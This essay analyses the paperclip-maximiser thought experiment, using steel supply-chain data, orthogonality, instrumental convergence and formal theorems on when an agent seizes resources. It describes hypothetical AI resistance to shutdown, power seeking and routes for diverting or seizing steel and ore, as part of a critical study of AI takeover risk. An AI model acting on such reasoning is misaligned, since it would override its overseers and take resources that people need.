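# Could a superintelligent system take the world's steel to make paperclips?

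## The paperclip example and what it was meant to show

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than people and whose only goal is to make paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to think about what happens to people when a very capable system pursues a goal that doesn't take them into account.

Paperclips are bent steel wire, so steel makes a convenient test case. Suppose such a system runs a paperclip factory. It starts with the wire in the warehouse and buys more when that runs low. Then it redirects coils that a bridge contractor had ordered, and later it builds or seizes mines, mills and railway wagons. The bridge stays unfinished because steel used in it adds no paperclips to the count, not because the system is hostile to bridges.

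The example entered the academic literature through *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom described how a superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. He defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no single person could, but they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect.

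Bostrom used paperclips twice in the paper. He first argued that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he described how a well-meaning team of programmers might give it such a goal by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The superintelligence would then turn the whole planet, and after that more and more of space, into factories for paperclips. Bostrom said little more about the example. He mentioned no steel or factory owner, and he did not describe the steps between the programmers' mistake and the transformation of the earth.

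Bostrom may not have invented the example either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes he was the first to say "paperclips", on a mailing list. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript, he acknowledged that it could have been Bostrom.

### What the paper takes for granted

A system with a mistaken goal would need a great deal of power to cover the planet in paperclip factories, and Bostrom mostly assumed it would have that power. He thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful and "quite possibly" unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat any attempt to block its top goal. It could kill other agents, persuade them or get in their way. He expected it to quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee,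 including mature molecular manufacturing (building objects molecule by molecule) and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He also thought AI might go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days rather than years, which would leave little time to react.

Bostrom did argue for one assumption, that such a clever system would keep such a silly goal. He reasoned that an agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If it now aims at paperclips, turning itself into something that aims at poetry would mean fewer paperclips, so it would judge the change to be a bad move. He limited this argument to systems with one clearly identified top goal, which people, with their competing drives, may not have. He recommended that designers give a superintelligence such a top goal, because a friendly one would be just as hard to change.

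Bostrom later called the kind of power he assumed a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough that nobody else can prevent a system from getting its way. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that how much superiority is sufficient depends on the circumstances. A technology that could have enabled someone to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

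If a system has that advantage and molecular manufacturing as well, the paperclip ending follows almost at once. Steel hardly matters then, since the system can use nearly any matter. The steel version is harder for the system because it has neither. It relies on existing mills, so it has to get its metal through contracts, trains and people who can refuse. But it can do damage long before it dominates anything, since a few missing deliveries will stop a building site. Bostrom (2012) accepted limits of this sort in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources may often find that getting more isn't worth the effort, and that the same may hold for an agent with rivals of similar strength.

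### A narrow goal and a general ability

In the example, making paperclips is the system's final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, and acquiring steel is an instrumental goal, meaning one it pursues because it helps achieve the final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses the same distinction to examine instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful.

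A maximiser is a system that always picks the plan it expects to yield the most of what it values. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, makes this exact: the value of an outcome is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If clip number *i* lasts *tᵢ* seconds, the score is

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

The system's score adds up how long each paperclip lasts, so two clips that last a year each count the same as one that lasts two years. The billionth clip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long, and the total has no upper limit. Nothing else is counted, so a hospital affects the score only through its effect on paperclips. The system only has to prefer, among the plans it has evaluated, the one it expects to score highest, so it can still make mistakes.

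A narrow goal does not imply narrow ability, though people who find the example absurd have often confused the two. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky separates them by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would get very good at making paperclips, but they would also go on growing food, researching better methods and defending themselves, because a starving or conquered civilisation makes few paperclips. Yudkowsky claims that a system pursuing paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective as a civilisation making them for the money.

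The general form of the claim is what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so being skilled at it doesn't determine which goal a system has. He allowed for some odd exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

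Many people first object that anything so intelligent would see that paperclips are pointless. Bostrom replies that there may be objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them may feel moved to act on them, but a system could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that grasp requires. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could plan the rest of his week impeccably. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) probes the theory from four directions, including moral realism, the view that objective moral facts exist, and the messiness of human motivation. Yudkowsky agrees that making a human smarter can change that human's values. The thesis requires only that some possible agents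 could become smarter without such a change. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version on much the same grounds, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical models and as physical systems.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what developers are likely to build. On that question, Bostrom guessed that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than a humanlike set of values. His guess now looks weaker, because language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn a good deal about human values from enormous amounts of human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He argues that a language model asked to design a system for maximum paperclip production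 would never propose feeding people into the machines, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

His deeper objection is that a system with one rigid goal would be overwhelmed by the number of possible futures. Real situations branch into far too many for any agent to check, and an agent needs a rich set of values to judge what deserves attention. Even chess, at about 30 possible moves a turn for 60 turns, allows some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences.

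I find neither point decisive against the steel example.

Chess programs with a single final objective beat the best human players by learning which positions are worth examining. A paperclip maximiser could use the same kind of knowledge about what works. Heylighen can reply that chess, unlike the steel trade, is a closed world. His first point holds for grotesque steps, but outbidding another buyer for wire is ordinary business and common in human writing, so a filter that removes only what people would find preposterous would not remove it.

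### Two readings of the example

Most people encounter the example as a story about a careless order. In The Register's 2015 retelling, the owners of a paperclip venture want a few factories and more money, and the superintelligence gives them a universe of paperclips. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which the system achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats what people meant by it. Heylighen compares it to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

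Asking for a limited number of paperclips is weaker protection than it looks. Bostrom considered a system whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but a maximiser would carry on as long as checking did not set back its goal and no other action would advance that goal more.

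Yudkowsky regards the factory version as a distortion of his original story. He worried that an AI would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" that happened to score highest on tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. In his version, a research laboratory tries to give its system a sensible goal, but the technique fails and the system ends up pursuing something worthless that nobody ordered. He told Harris that Google's researchers would not be so foolish as to set paperclips as a goal.

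Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes the difference in the field's terms. In an outer alignment failure, people give the system the wrong goal, while in an inner alignment failure, its internal processes converge on a different goal from the one they gave it. The entry's new title is meant to avoid suggesting a paperclip factory. Bostrom's 2003 sentence about programmers who make a mistake in designing a goal system could describe either failure.

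Later writing on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, emphasizes the second reading. Tarsney, for example, restates the orthogonality thesis as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. The argument for risk then also needs the premise that developers will struggle to be confident before deployment that they have removed unwanted tendencies. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether this will be hard.

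In the steel example, the two readings differ in who would know the system's goal. If the owners ordered paperclips, they know the goal, and an auditor who sees wire purchases climbing has some idea what to suspect. If the goal came out of training, the system might be running a freight company whose contracts never mention paperclips, and nobody would have a reason to check how much wire it buys.

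On either reading, Bostrom offered an illustration, not a forecast. He described the 2003 paper as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few selected ideas, and he has since treated the paperclips as a stand-in for a wider class of failures. He does make a claim about that wider class. In a question-and-answer piece for Oxford University Press (2014), he wrote that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. Showing that no company will ever build a paperclip maximiser doesn't refute that claim. A better objection would question whether an agent could become that capable.

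### Where readers of the example disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what goals the system would have. In the conversation that MIRI published, Harris said that the physicist David Deutsch thinks of future AIs as something like our descendants, whose values would grow out of ours. Yudkowsky replied that what a computer system does when someone switches it on is an empirical question that no definition of intelligence can settle.

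Other readers accept the strange goal but doubt that taking things would serve it, since a factory can get steel without conflict by paying its suppliers. Tarsney reports that two philosophers also question whether such a system would seek power. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count seeking power among them, and Thorstad finds that the formal arguments for power-seeking do not establish what their proponents claim.

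How the system would gain control is a separate question. Bostrom's superintelligence persuades or overpowers anyone who tries to stop it, but a company might also put a system in charge of purchasing and production because the system does the job well.

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, again by Harris's account, has said he would stop an AI that started making too many paperclips by unplugging it or shooting it with a shotgun. Bostrom's example assumes a superintelligence without rivals, so the plan would fail there. If the system still relied on someone else's mill for steel, the plan's success would depend on whether anyone noticed in time and had the authority to act.

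## How steel could be rerouted to paperclip factories, and who would go without

Steel passes through several businesses before it becomes a paperclip, and at each one somebody decides where it goes next. A system trying to get more steel would have to change some of those decisions. It would gain most by acting early, before a mill rolls the steel into girders or car panels, which are very hard to turn into wire.

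### From ore to paperclip

Most steel starts as iron ore. Mines produced 2.6 billion tonnes of it in 2024, according to *World Steel in Figures* (2026), the yearly statistics from the World Steel Association, the industry's trade body. A blast furnace turns the ore into liquid iron, and a second furnace blows oxygen through the iron to make steel. This process made 69% of the world's steel in 2025. Electric furnaces, which can run on scrap, made nearly all the rest. Steelmakers then cast the steel into wide slabs or narrower lengths called billets.

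Mills roll slabs into plate and sheet, and billets into bars and wire rod, the starting material for paperclips. AIST's *U.S. Wire Rod Producers Applaud Decision in Trade Case vs. China*, a news item from an American steel technology association, describes wire rod as a roughly round, hot-rolled product less than 19 millimetres across, wound into irregular coils. Most of it goes to wire drawers, who pull it through smaller and smaller holes. Drawing rod of a common thickness, 5.5 millimetres, down to paperclip wire makes it about 38 times as long.

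The best public account of the last step, turning wire into paperclips, is the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain Paper Clips from the People's Republic of China* (1994). The commission investigated after American manufacturers complained that Chinese competitors were selling paperclips too cheaply. Its report describes a factory that buys wire, draws it down to its final thickness and winds it onto large spools. A rotary machine then bends the wire in several places and cuts it, and the finished clips drop into boxes of 100. Raw material, mostly wire, made up more than two-thirds of the cost of goods sold in 1993.

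At each step, people rely on a record to know what to do with the metal. Ore leaves a mine under a sales contract and travels on a booked ship or train. At the steelworks, a production schedule sets which grade to melt, whether to cast slabs or billets, and which rolling line each piece goes to. Planners build that schedule from customers' purchase orders, which give the grade, diameter, quantity and delivery date. Transport bookings then set the address each coil goes to. The wire drawer and the clip factory keep their own work orders and stock records.

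Few people who handle the steel see more than one or two of these records. A crane driver, for example, loads the coils on the day's list and has no particular reason to ask why they are on it.

To a system that makes paperclips, the schedule for casting steel would matter far more than records of finished steel. Before casting, a change to the schedule can turn a furnace-load of steel into billets for rod, if the works has the right casting and rolling equipment. Once a mill has rolled the steel into plate, someone would have to cut it up, melt it and cast it again. Sheet, strip and plate made up just over half of the steel that countries exported in 2025, about 234 of 455 million tonnes in the World Steel Association's figures. Wire rod accounted for 27.7 million tonnes and drawn wire for 9.2 million, together about 8%. Exports are only a rough guide to what mills produce, but they suggest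 that most finished steel is the wrong shape for paperclips.

### How many paperclips the steel would make

The most common American paperclip, the No. 1, uses wire between 0.034 and 0.036 inches thick, as the U.S. International Trade Commission noted when it reviewed the duty on Chinese paperclips in 2023. Take 0.035 inches, which is 0.0889 centimetres, and assume that a clip contains 10 centimetres of wire. Steel weighs about 7.85 grams per cubic centimetre, so

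weight = π × (0.0889 ÷ 2)² × 10 × 7.85 ≈ 0.49 grams

Half a gram is a close enough estimate of a paperclip's weight. American import statistics have used a heavier figure, 0.73 grams, which manufacturers supplied during the original investigation. Some of the difference may come from jumbo clips, which use thicker wire. Using the heavier figure would cut the number of clips from a given weight of steel by about a third.

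| Quantity | Steel, in tonnes | Paperclips at 0.5 g each |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. paperclip imports, 2021 | 260 | 521 million |
| All U.S. paperclip use, 1993 | under 7,500 | under 15 billion |
| One cargo of wire rod | 20,000 | 40 billion |
| World exports of drawn wire, 2025 | 9.2 million | 18 trillion |
| World exports of wire rod, 2025 | 27.7 million | 55 trillion |
| World use of finished steel, 2025 | 1,718 million | 3.4 quadrillion |

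The figure for American use in 1993 is an upper limit. The U.S. International Trade Commission withheld the total to protect companies' confidential data, but it reported that the United States imported 4.9 billion clips from China that year, more than a third of the market. The market was therefore below 15 billion clips, and one 20,000-tonne cargo could have supplied it for more than two years.

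Demand has fallen since, with imports from all countries dropping from 5.7 billion clips in 1993 to 521 million in 2021. Manufacturers told the U.S. International Trade Commission that offices and homes were using less paper, and that the pandemic had reduced demand further by sending people home to work. According to the Commission's 2023 review, China exported $204 million of paperclips and similar office products in 2021, more than ten times what Americans spent on paperclips. American spending was therefore below about $20 million, which would buy fewer than 6 billion clips at the average import price of $3.60 per thousand.

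World demand for paperclips is harder to estimate, but trade figures give a rough idea of it. Global exports in the category that includes paperclips were worth $273 million. At the American import price, that much money would buy about 76 billion clips, which would weigh 38,000 tonnes, or about as much as two cargoes of wire rod. This estimate leaves out clips sold in the country where they were made, and it counts many products that are not clips.

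An ordinary paperclip business, however well run, would run out of customers before it took enough steel for anyone else to notice. The scenario requires a maximiser, a system that would keep making paperclips whether or not anybody bought them. Each year the world's steel supply comes to 209 kilograms per person, enough to give everyone about 418,000 paperclips.

### Reassigning: steel the system already controls

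Suppose a company has given the system control over a steelworks, a wire plant and a clip factory. The system can start by taking wire meant for nails or springs and sending it to the clip machines. This requires a change to the production schedule but no new supplier. How much wire the system can redirect depends on how much steel the company makes.

The largest steelmaker, China Baowu Group, made 124.8 million tonnes in 2025, under 7% of the world's crude steel (steel as it comes from the furnace, before rolling). The top five companies made about 19%, and the top fifty about 61%. A system would need to run more than thirty of the largest steelmakers to control half of world output. Production is more concentrated by country. China made 52% of the total, but that output came from dozens of separate firms with their own schedules and customers.

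A very large steelmaker would still give the system more metal than it could use. One year of Baowu's output could be made into about 250 trillion paperclips if there were enough machines.

The number of paperclip machines would limit how much steel could be rerouted. The fastest American machines in the 1994 investigation made 4,000 clips a minute, while Chinese machines made 200. A machine making 4,000 a minute nonstop uses about 2 kilograms of steel a minute, or 1,050 tonnes a year. One 20,000-tonne cargo would supply 19 such machines for a year, and using Baowu's annual output would take almost 120,000. Manufacturers also dedicate each machine to one size of clip and have to retool it considerably to make another. Wire drawing is a further bottleneck, because the 40 billion clips from that one cargo would need 4 million kilometres of thin wire. Wire is drawn from rod, and a steelworks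 that makes mostly sheet for cars may have no rod line.

Reassigning steel would therefore hurt the company's own customers before it produced many more paperclips. A builder waiting for nails would be unable to get them from the wire plant, while coils of wire piled up in front of the clip machines.

### Buying: steel from willing sellers

Wire rod is easy to buy. When the U.S. International Trade Commission reviewed duties on wire rod in 2023, it found that rod from different countries was largely interchangeable and that price mattered a great deal to purchasers. Spot sales (one-off deals outside a long-term contract) were common. American producers named 99 possible rod makers in the ten countries under review. Having so many sellers also makes it difficult for any one buyer to corner the market.

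A system that buys steel gets whatever its money will buy, and each extra tonne tends to cost more than the last. Economists measure how buyers respond to price with an elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 0.3 means that a 1% rise in price leads buyers to purchase about 0.3% less, which is a weak response. It would suit a product that builders and manufacturers cannot easily replace. Assume that figure for steel, and assume that supply is fixed. If the system takes 10% of the supply, the price has to rise until everyone else is content with the remaining 90%:

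new price ÷ old price = 0.9^(−1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 1.42

The price goes up by about 42%. The other buyers then spend 28% more in total (0.9 × 1.42 = 1.28) for 10% less steel. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price rise would be about 23%, and with 0.2, about 69%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the elasticity is an assumption and buyers in different trades would respond differently.

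Ten per cent of world supply is also an enormous purchase. It comes to 172 million tonnes, more than India used in 2025.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that steel supply is fixed. *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts the world's steelmaking capacity at 2,445 million tonnes in 2025, of which mills used 76%. That left almost 600 million tonnes unused, more than three times what the system would be buying. Mills would make more steel if prices rose. If they raised output by half a per cent for every 1% rise in price, the same purchase would push the price up by only about 13%.

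Restarting furnaces and bringing in ore takes time, so the 42% is closer to what might happen in the first weeks, and the 13% to what might happen later. The OECD worries that the world has far too much steelmaking capacity, and many struggling mills would welcome a customer who wanted unlimited wire.

Having spare furnaces does not mean having spare lines to roll wire rod, however. If the system bought only wire rod, it would be buying in a much smaller market than the one for all steel. A tenth of the world's rod exports is 2.8 million tonnes, enough for 5.5 trillion clips. Buying that much could make rod scarcer or more expensive for makers of nails, springs and chain, while barely changing the price of girders.

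The system would also need income from something other than paperclips to pay for the steel. At $3.60 per thousand clips, a tonne of steel makes about $7,200 worth of clips, but a few shiploads would satisfy every customer in the world. After that, each extra clip would cost money to make and bring in almost nothing.

### Diverting: steel that belongs to somebody else

A system that can't afford more steel or persuade the steel's owners to sell might redirect it. The bridge contractor from the opening example could lose coils this way, because manufacturers use rod to make the high-strength strand inside prestressed concrete. A clip factory might reject that grade of steel for quality reasons, but a system that counted only the number of clips would have less reason to.

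One diverted 20,000-tonne cargo of steel rod would be enough to make 40 billion clips, and the system would not have to outbid anyone for it. But the owner would expect the cargo on a particular date, and it would have to arrive somewhere with a crane, a warehouse and people to unload it. Unlike reassigning or buying steel, diverting it also requires some influence over other companies' records or workers.

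To divert 10% of the world's finished steel in lots of 20,000 tonnes, the system would have to redirect about 8,600 cargoes a year, or nearly 24 a day. This would be equivalent to more than half of the 297.5 million tonnes traded between the world's regions in 2025. Much of the steel that isn't traded between regions never passes through a port.

The shape of the steel also limits how much the system could use. Paperclip machines need wire, so they can't use ship plate. The system could have the plate cut up and melted in an electric furnace, since scrap is already the main raw material for wire rod in the United States. This would take time and energy, and some metal would be lost. The furnace would also have to be at a mill that could cast billets and roll them into rod.

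A system that expects to have more furnaces next year could take a shipyard's steel plate now and store it. Storing the plate would produce no paperclips, but the shipyard would be short of steel from the day the delivery failed to arrive. How fast a system can make paperclips is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can cause harm.

Diverting steel earlier would avoid the problem of shape. If the system could influence another company's casting schedule, it could have the steel cast as billets instead of made into girders. That would require control inside that company's steelworks, which is much more than it would need to change a delivery address.

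### Building: new mines, mills and machines

Once the system has used the available rod, it can get more by building new plants or seizing existing ones. Building is the only stage with no obvious limit other than the planet's ore and energy and the time construction takes.

At the pace people build, adding steelmaking capacity takes considerable time. The OECD counts 46.7 million tonnes of new annual capacity under way for 2026 to 2028, and another 92.1 million that companies have planned but not committed to. If every project went ahead and nothing closed, world capacity would grow by 5.7% in three years. India, which has recently expanded faster than any other country, added about 10 million tonnes of capacity a year between 2021 and 2025.

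A superintelligence might organise construction much better than people do, but it would still need equipment makers, concrete and power lines unless it had something like the molecular manufacturing Bostrom imagined.

With so much steelmaking capacity idle, a sensible maximiser would start by building the rod lines, wire-drawing plants and clip machines it lacks, rather than more steelworks. Turning all the world's finished steel into paperclips would take about 1.6 million machines running at 4,000 clips a minute. Clip machines, at least, look easy to multiply. American producers argued in the 2023 review that their Chinese rivals could expand quickly because making paperclips needs little technology or capital.

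Seizing existing facilities could be faster than building new ones, and a system might start with iron ore because its supply is much more concentrated than that of steel. Australia and Brazil provided 74% of the world's iron ore exports in 2024. Japan and South Korea mined almost none and imported about 166 million tonnes between them. A system that controlled a handful of mining regions and their ports could send the ore to its own furnaces, leaving steelworks in many other countries without enough.

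Building also takes energy and water. Making a tonne of crude steel uses 20.95 gigajoules of energy on average, much of it from coal, according to the World Steel Association. It also uses 8.5 cubic metres of fresh water, of which 2.3 cubic metres do not go back to the source. The steel for one paperclip therefore takes about 10 kilojoules and a little under a teaspoon of water, not counting what it takes to draw the wire. Running the world's idle steel capacity at those rates would add almost a third to the industry's energy use and consume about 1.4 billion cubic metres of water a year.

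Diverting existing steel requires no more energy or water for steelmaking, but if the system produces new steel, it competes with households and farms for both. A mill that might do no harm beside a large river could leave people short of water in a dry region.

### Who would go without

Buildings and infrastructure use 52% of the world's steel. Mechanical equipment takes 16%, cars and other road vehicles 12%, and metal products 10%. Other transport accounts for 5%, electrical equipment for 3% and domestic appliances for 2%. If the system took a tenth of all steel and every use shrank in proportion, construction would lose about 89 million tonnes a year and electrical equipment about 5 million.

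The losses would probably not be spread evenly among steel users. A system that took wire rod would first affect manufacturers of nails, chain and springs, tyre makers who use steel cord, and builders who use prestressed concrete. Rod is a small part of the steel trade, but construction, vehicles, energy and farming all need it, so a shortage could spread well beyond that part, for example by leaving carmakers without the springs they need to make a usable car.

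The 10% cut in the price calculation is an average, and poorer importers would probably bear more than their share. South Koreans used 844 kilograms of finished steel each in 2025, much of it in ships and cars for export, while the average for Africa was 29 kilograms. Africa used 45 million tonnes and imported about 28 million from other regions, so many African buyers have to compete with the rest of the world on price. If the price of steel rose 42%, a shipyard with a full order book might pay and pass the cost on, while a town that had saved up for a water tower might have to give it up.

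How serious all this becomes depends on whether people face a delay, a shortage or a threat to their survival.

A delay means that a particular buyer gets steel late. Reassigning steel inside one company or diverting a few shipments could cause one. The world uses 20,000 tonnes of finished steel about every six minutes, so losing one cargo of that size would make no difference to the total, but it could matter a great deal to the buyer. A bridge contractor might find replacement coils within weeks, but the crew would stand idle until then, and a delay to pipes for a broken water main could be dangerous.

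In a shortage, buyers as a group cannot get the steel they normally use at a price they can afford. To cause a general steel shortage, the system would have to buy or divert tens of millions of tonnes faster than idle mills could replace them. A shortage of wire rod might take only a few million tonnes. Reassigning steel could also cause a shortage if the system controlled the main supplier in a region that other suppliers could not quickly reach. Spare capacity would ease a shortage over time, unless the system bought the extra output too.

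A steel shortage would threaten survival only if people across a wide area lost food, water, heat or medical care for longer than their reserves lasted. A lack of new steel would cause that only slowly. Mills made about 28 billion tonnes of crude steel between 2010 and 2025, some fifteen times their 2025 output, and much of it is still in use. The danger would grow as pumps, transformers, railway track and farm machinery wore out and nobody could repair them. To threaten survival through steel alone, the system would have to divert or buy nearly all the new supply for years.

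Building new mills and wire plants could leave people without sooner, because the plants would use energy, water and land that people need to live. The system could also take steel that people already have, since electric furnaces can melt old bridges as readily as any other scrap. The steel that mills made in those sixteen years would make roughly 50 quadrillion paperclips.

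## The view that a capable system would take whatever it could use

A system would divert the bridge contractor's coils only if it had a reason to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed one in a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008, and later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined a robot whose only goal was to win at chess. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it couldn't win games while it was off. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and nothing in its own goal would make it care whom it hurt in the process.

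In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that the robot would seek resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. If other people already had them, it could turn to trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. The chess goal doesn't distinguish between these methods, so the robot would choose among them only by what it would lose and gain from each.

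Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which names five things that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word for them, "drives", because it suggests an urge, whereas most people have good reasons to file a tax return without having a drive to do it. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) makes a similar point using Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity. Once people give an artefact an end, whatever that end requires becomes necessary too, so a paperclip maximiser needs wire to make paperclips without having any urge to acquire metal.

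Bostrom also explained why a system might always have a use for more resources. With advanced technology, matter and energy can be turned into almost anything. Even a system that cared only about one small place could use resources from everywhere else to defend that place, or to run computers that worked out how to improve it. For example, a system that cared only about a single drawer of paperclips could use a continent's steel to guard it.

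MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's position, takes the argument furthest. It compares people facing a superintelligence to crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders clear without malice. People need air, sunlight, water and food, and a system could put all of these to other uses. Even if it took none of them directly, heat and waste from its building projects could make the planet unliveable. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. That estimate also depends on other claims, including that developers can't reliably give a superintelligence the right goals and that people would lose a fight with it, so someone could accept that steel is useful for almost any goal and still think the estimate far too high.

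### A model of taking what has no value in place

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a small mathematical model to find out when an agent would leave part of the world alone. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, which determines that region's next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. Some actions are available only where it has committed the right resources, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources are anything that makes further actions possible, such as steel, machines and know-how.

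When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total score. It is indifferent to any region whose score is the same whatever happens there.

For their model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares also define a "cheap lunch" as a plan within one region that returns everything the agent commits to it and, at some point, gives the agent something new. Their example is a solar panel, which takes energy to make and later returns more. A "free lunch" requires no resources to start.

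They prove three theorems about a region *i* that contains a cheap lunch.

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region *i*. If the agent has a way to take resources from the region (a "cheap lunch") that needs only resources some best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. This is a weak result, because an equally good plan might leave the region alone.

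*Theorem 2.* Let *u* be the best score the agent can get in the other regions without resources from region *i*. Suppose resources from region *i* would make possible a plan *b* for those regions, with U(b) > u. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every best plan takes resources from it.

*Theorem 3.* Now suppose the agent does care about region *i*. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between its scores for the best and worst states the region could be in. If

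U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

every best plan still takes resources from the region. The proof is simple accounting. The most the agent can lose by ruining the region is Δuᵢ, and it gains more than that elsewhere.

Suppose a 20,000-tonne cargo of steel is reserved for a very large hospital under construction. Diverting the cargo would add 40 billion paperclips, so U(b) = u + 40 billion. Suppose the system also values the hospital, and the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the hospital is worth 1 billion clips to the system. Because the gain from the steel exceeds that difference, every best plan draws resources from the hospital's region.

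This system would give up a billion clips, or 500 tonnes of steel, to save the hospital, but it wouldn't give up 20,000 tonnes. The theorem still doesn't imply that the system would take the whole cargo. If leaving the last 100 tonnes would let the hospital open, the system would leave them, since they would make only 200 million clips.

If the system valued the hospital at 50 billion clips, Theorem 3 would not apply. The hospital might be safe, or the system might still take any beams the building didn't need to stay standing.

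Strictly, no real diversion is a cheap lunch, because the formal definition requires every step to return what the agent put in, and a lorry uses up diesel. The same reasoning still holds if the whole plan is feasible and its gain, minus the clips the system could have made with the fuel and the lorry's time, is larger than Δuᵢ.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of slots. A slot contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

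If a region has zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of that region's slots. If the region has some weight, the agent burns the region's slots or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0.

A small case makes this easier to follow. A factory has the slots 0 0 0, and each 1 there is worth one point. A town has the slots 1 0 1, and each 1 there is worth *w* points. Without the town's energy, the factory has to burn one slot to change another, so it ends up with a single 1. The best plan overall depends on *w*:

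| Value of a 1 in the town | What the best plan does to the town | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Burns all three slots | 3 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Keeps both 1s and burns the 0 | 2 + 2w |
| Above 1 | Keeps both 1s and turns the 0 into a 1 | 1 + 3w |

Theorem 3 applies here when 3 > 1 + 3*w*, that is, when *w* is below two-thirds. At *w* = 0.8 the theorem does not apply, but the agent still burns the town's 0. When *w* is above 1, the agent stops taking energy from the town and instead burns factory slots to improve it. If the 0 stands for a park that the townspeople like as it is, they lose the park whatever the value of *w*.

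Some of this harshness comes from the scoring rule, which never gives a 0 any value. An agent that valued the town's exact pattern highly enough would leave it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and they propose two remedies, which are to give the agent a goal that includes what people want for their own region or to avoid building powerful agents that maximise anything.

People who hold this view also argue that a superintelligence would have reason to use the earth's energy even though space has far more. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly another 100 million. If the steel in one paperclip takes 10 kilojoules to make, the sunlight on each square metre could power the production of steel for about 1,000 clips a day, assuming no energy was wasted. Anyone who expects the system to leave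 the land alone has to show that taking it would not be worthwhile.

### What the model assumes

The agent in the model always finds the best plan, which in any realistic world would require it to know more or less everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a system that only approximates perfect planning would probably take the same resources if it could work out how. That seems right, but it leaves open how capable the system would have to be to work out how to divert a cargo.

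The regions are also independent, so what the agent does in one can affect the others only by changing the resources it has to spend. In the steel trade, a missing cargo would lead the hospital's builders to call the shipping company, then perhaps the police, and an investigation could close the clip factory. The model can't represent this if the hospital and the factory are separate regions. If they are one region, the system is no longer indifferent to that region, and Δuᵢ includes everything it could lose at the factory. A threat to close the factory could then make Theorem 3 inapplicable, even if the system cared nothing for hospitals.

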